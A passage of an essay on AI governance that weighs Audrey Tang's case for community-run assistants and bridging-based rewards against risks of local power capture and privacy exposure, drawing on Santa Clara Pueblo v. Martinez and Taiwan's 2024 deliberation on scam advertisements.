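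Other groups can copy these procedures more easily than they can claim the authority behind them. Indigenous peoples claim collective rights as peoples with their own political institutions, many of which predate the surrounding state. A subreddit or a list of patients has no comparable claim over its members. Even a self-governing people can have rules that disadvantage some of its own members. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), Julia Martinez challenged a tribal rule that denied membership to the children of women who married outside the tribe, but not to those of men who did. The US Supreme Court held that she could not bring the claim in federal court, which left her children without membership. Many people defend the decision as essential to tribal sovereignty.

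### Community-run assistants and local power

Tang wants communities to run their own assistants, tuned to their history, dialect and norms. Otherwise, Tang argues, a few companies will choose the data and enforce their rules in private, much as social media platforms tried to moderate the whole world from head office. Tang sees a better approach in Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Volunteers write clarifications on posts, and X displays one only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Tang would similarly reward models for answers that opposing sides find reasonable.

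The main evidence comes from Taiwan's campaign against scam advertisements that used faked videos of celebrities. In 2024, the government sent 200,000 random text messages asking citizens what to do. A sample of 447 people, matched to the population by age, education, region and occupation, deliberated in groups of ten. Within months, parliament passed new laws with unanimous support, and Tang reports that the scam advertisements had disappeared by 2025.

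This is a good example of ordinary people producing a workable policy quickly. It is much weaker evidence about contested norms, because almost everyone in Taiwan opposed fraud. The citizens also helped write laws for platforms, rather than training or running a model.

Community-run assistants may strengthen whoever already runs the community. Rewarding agreement between opposing sides does not always prevent this. Suppose a village has two rival clans, and 80% of each opposes telling unmarried girls about contraception. A ban would then look like common ground, although the girls in both clans might object to it. Tang's safeguards include oversight by representative citizen bodies and rules that let people take their data to another service. These help the girls only if they have a real voice in those bodies or another service they can use.

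A local operator is also more likely than a distant company to recognise the person asking. OpenAI receives the 15-year-old's question among millions of others, but if the charity's volunteers can read the conversations, one of them may know her mother. Tang also calls for transparent logs. These should record the assistant's rules and every change to them, but never what people ask it, because a community can control the rules without reading its members' questions. For a girl in her position, that privacy may matter more than anything in the rules.
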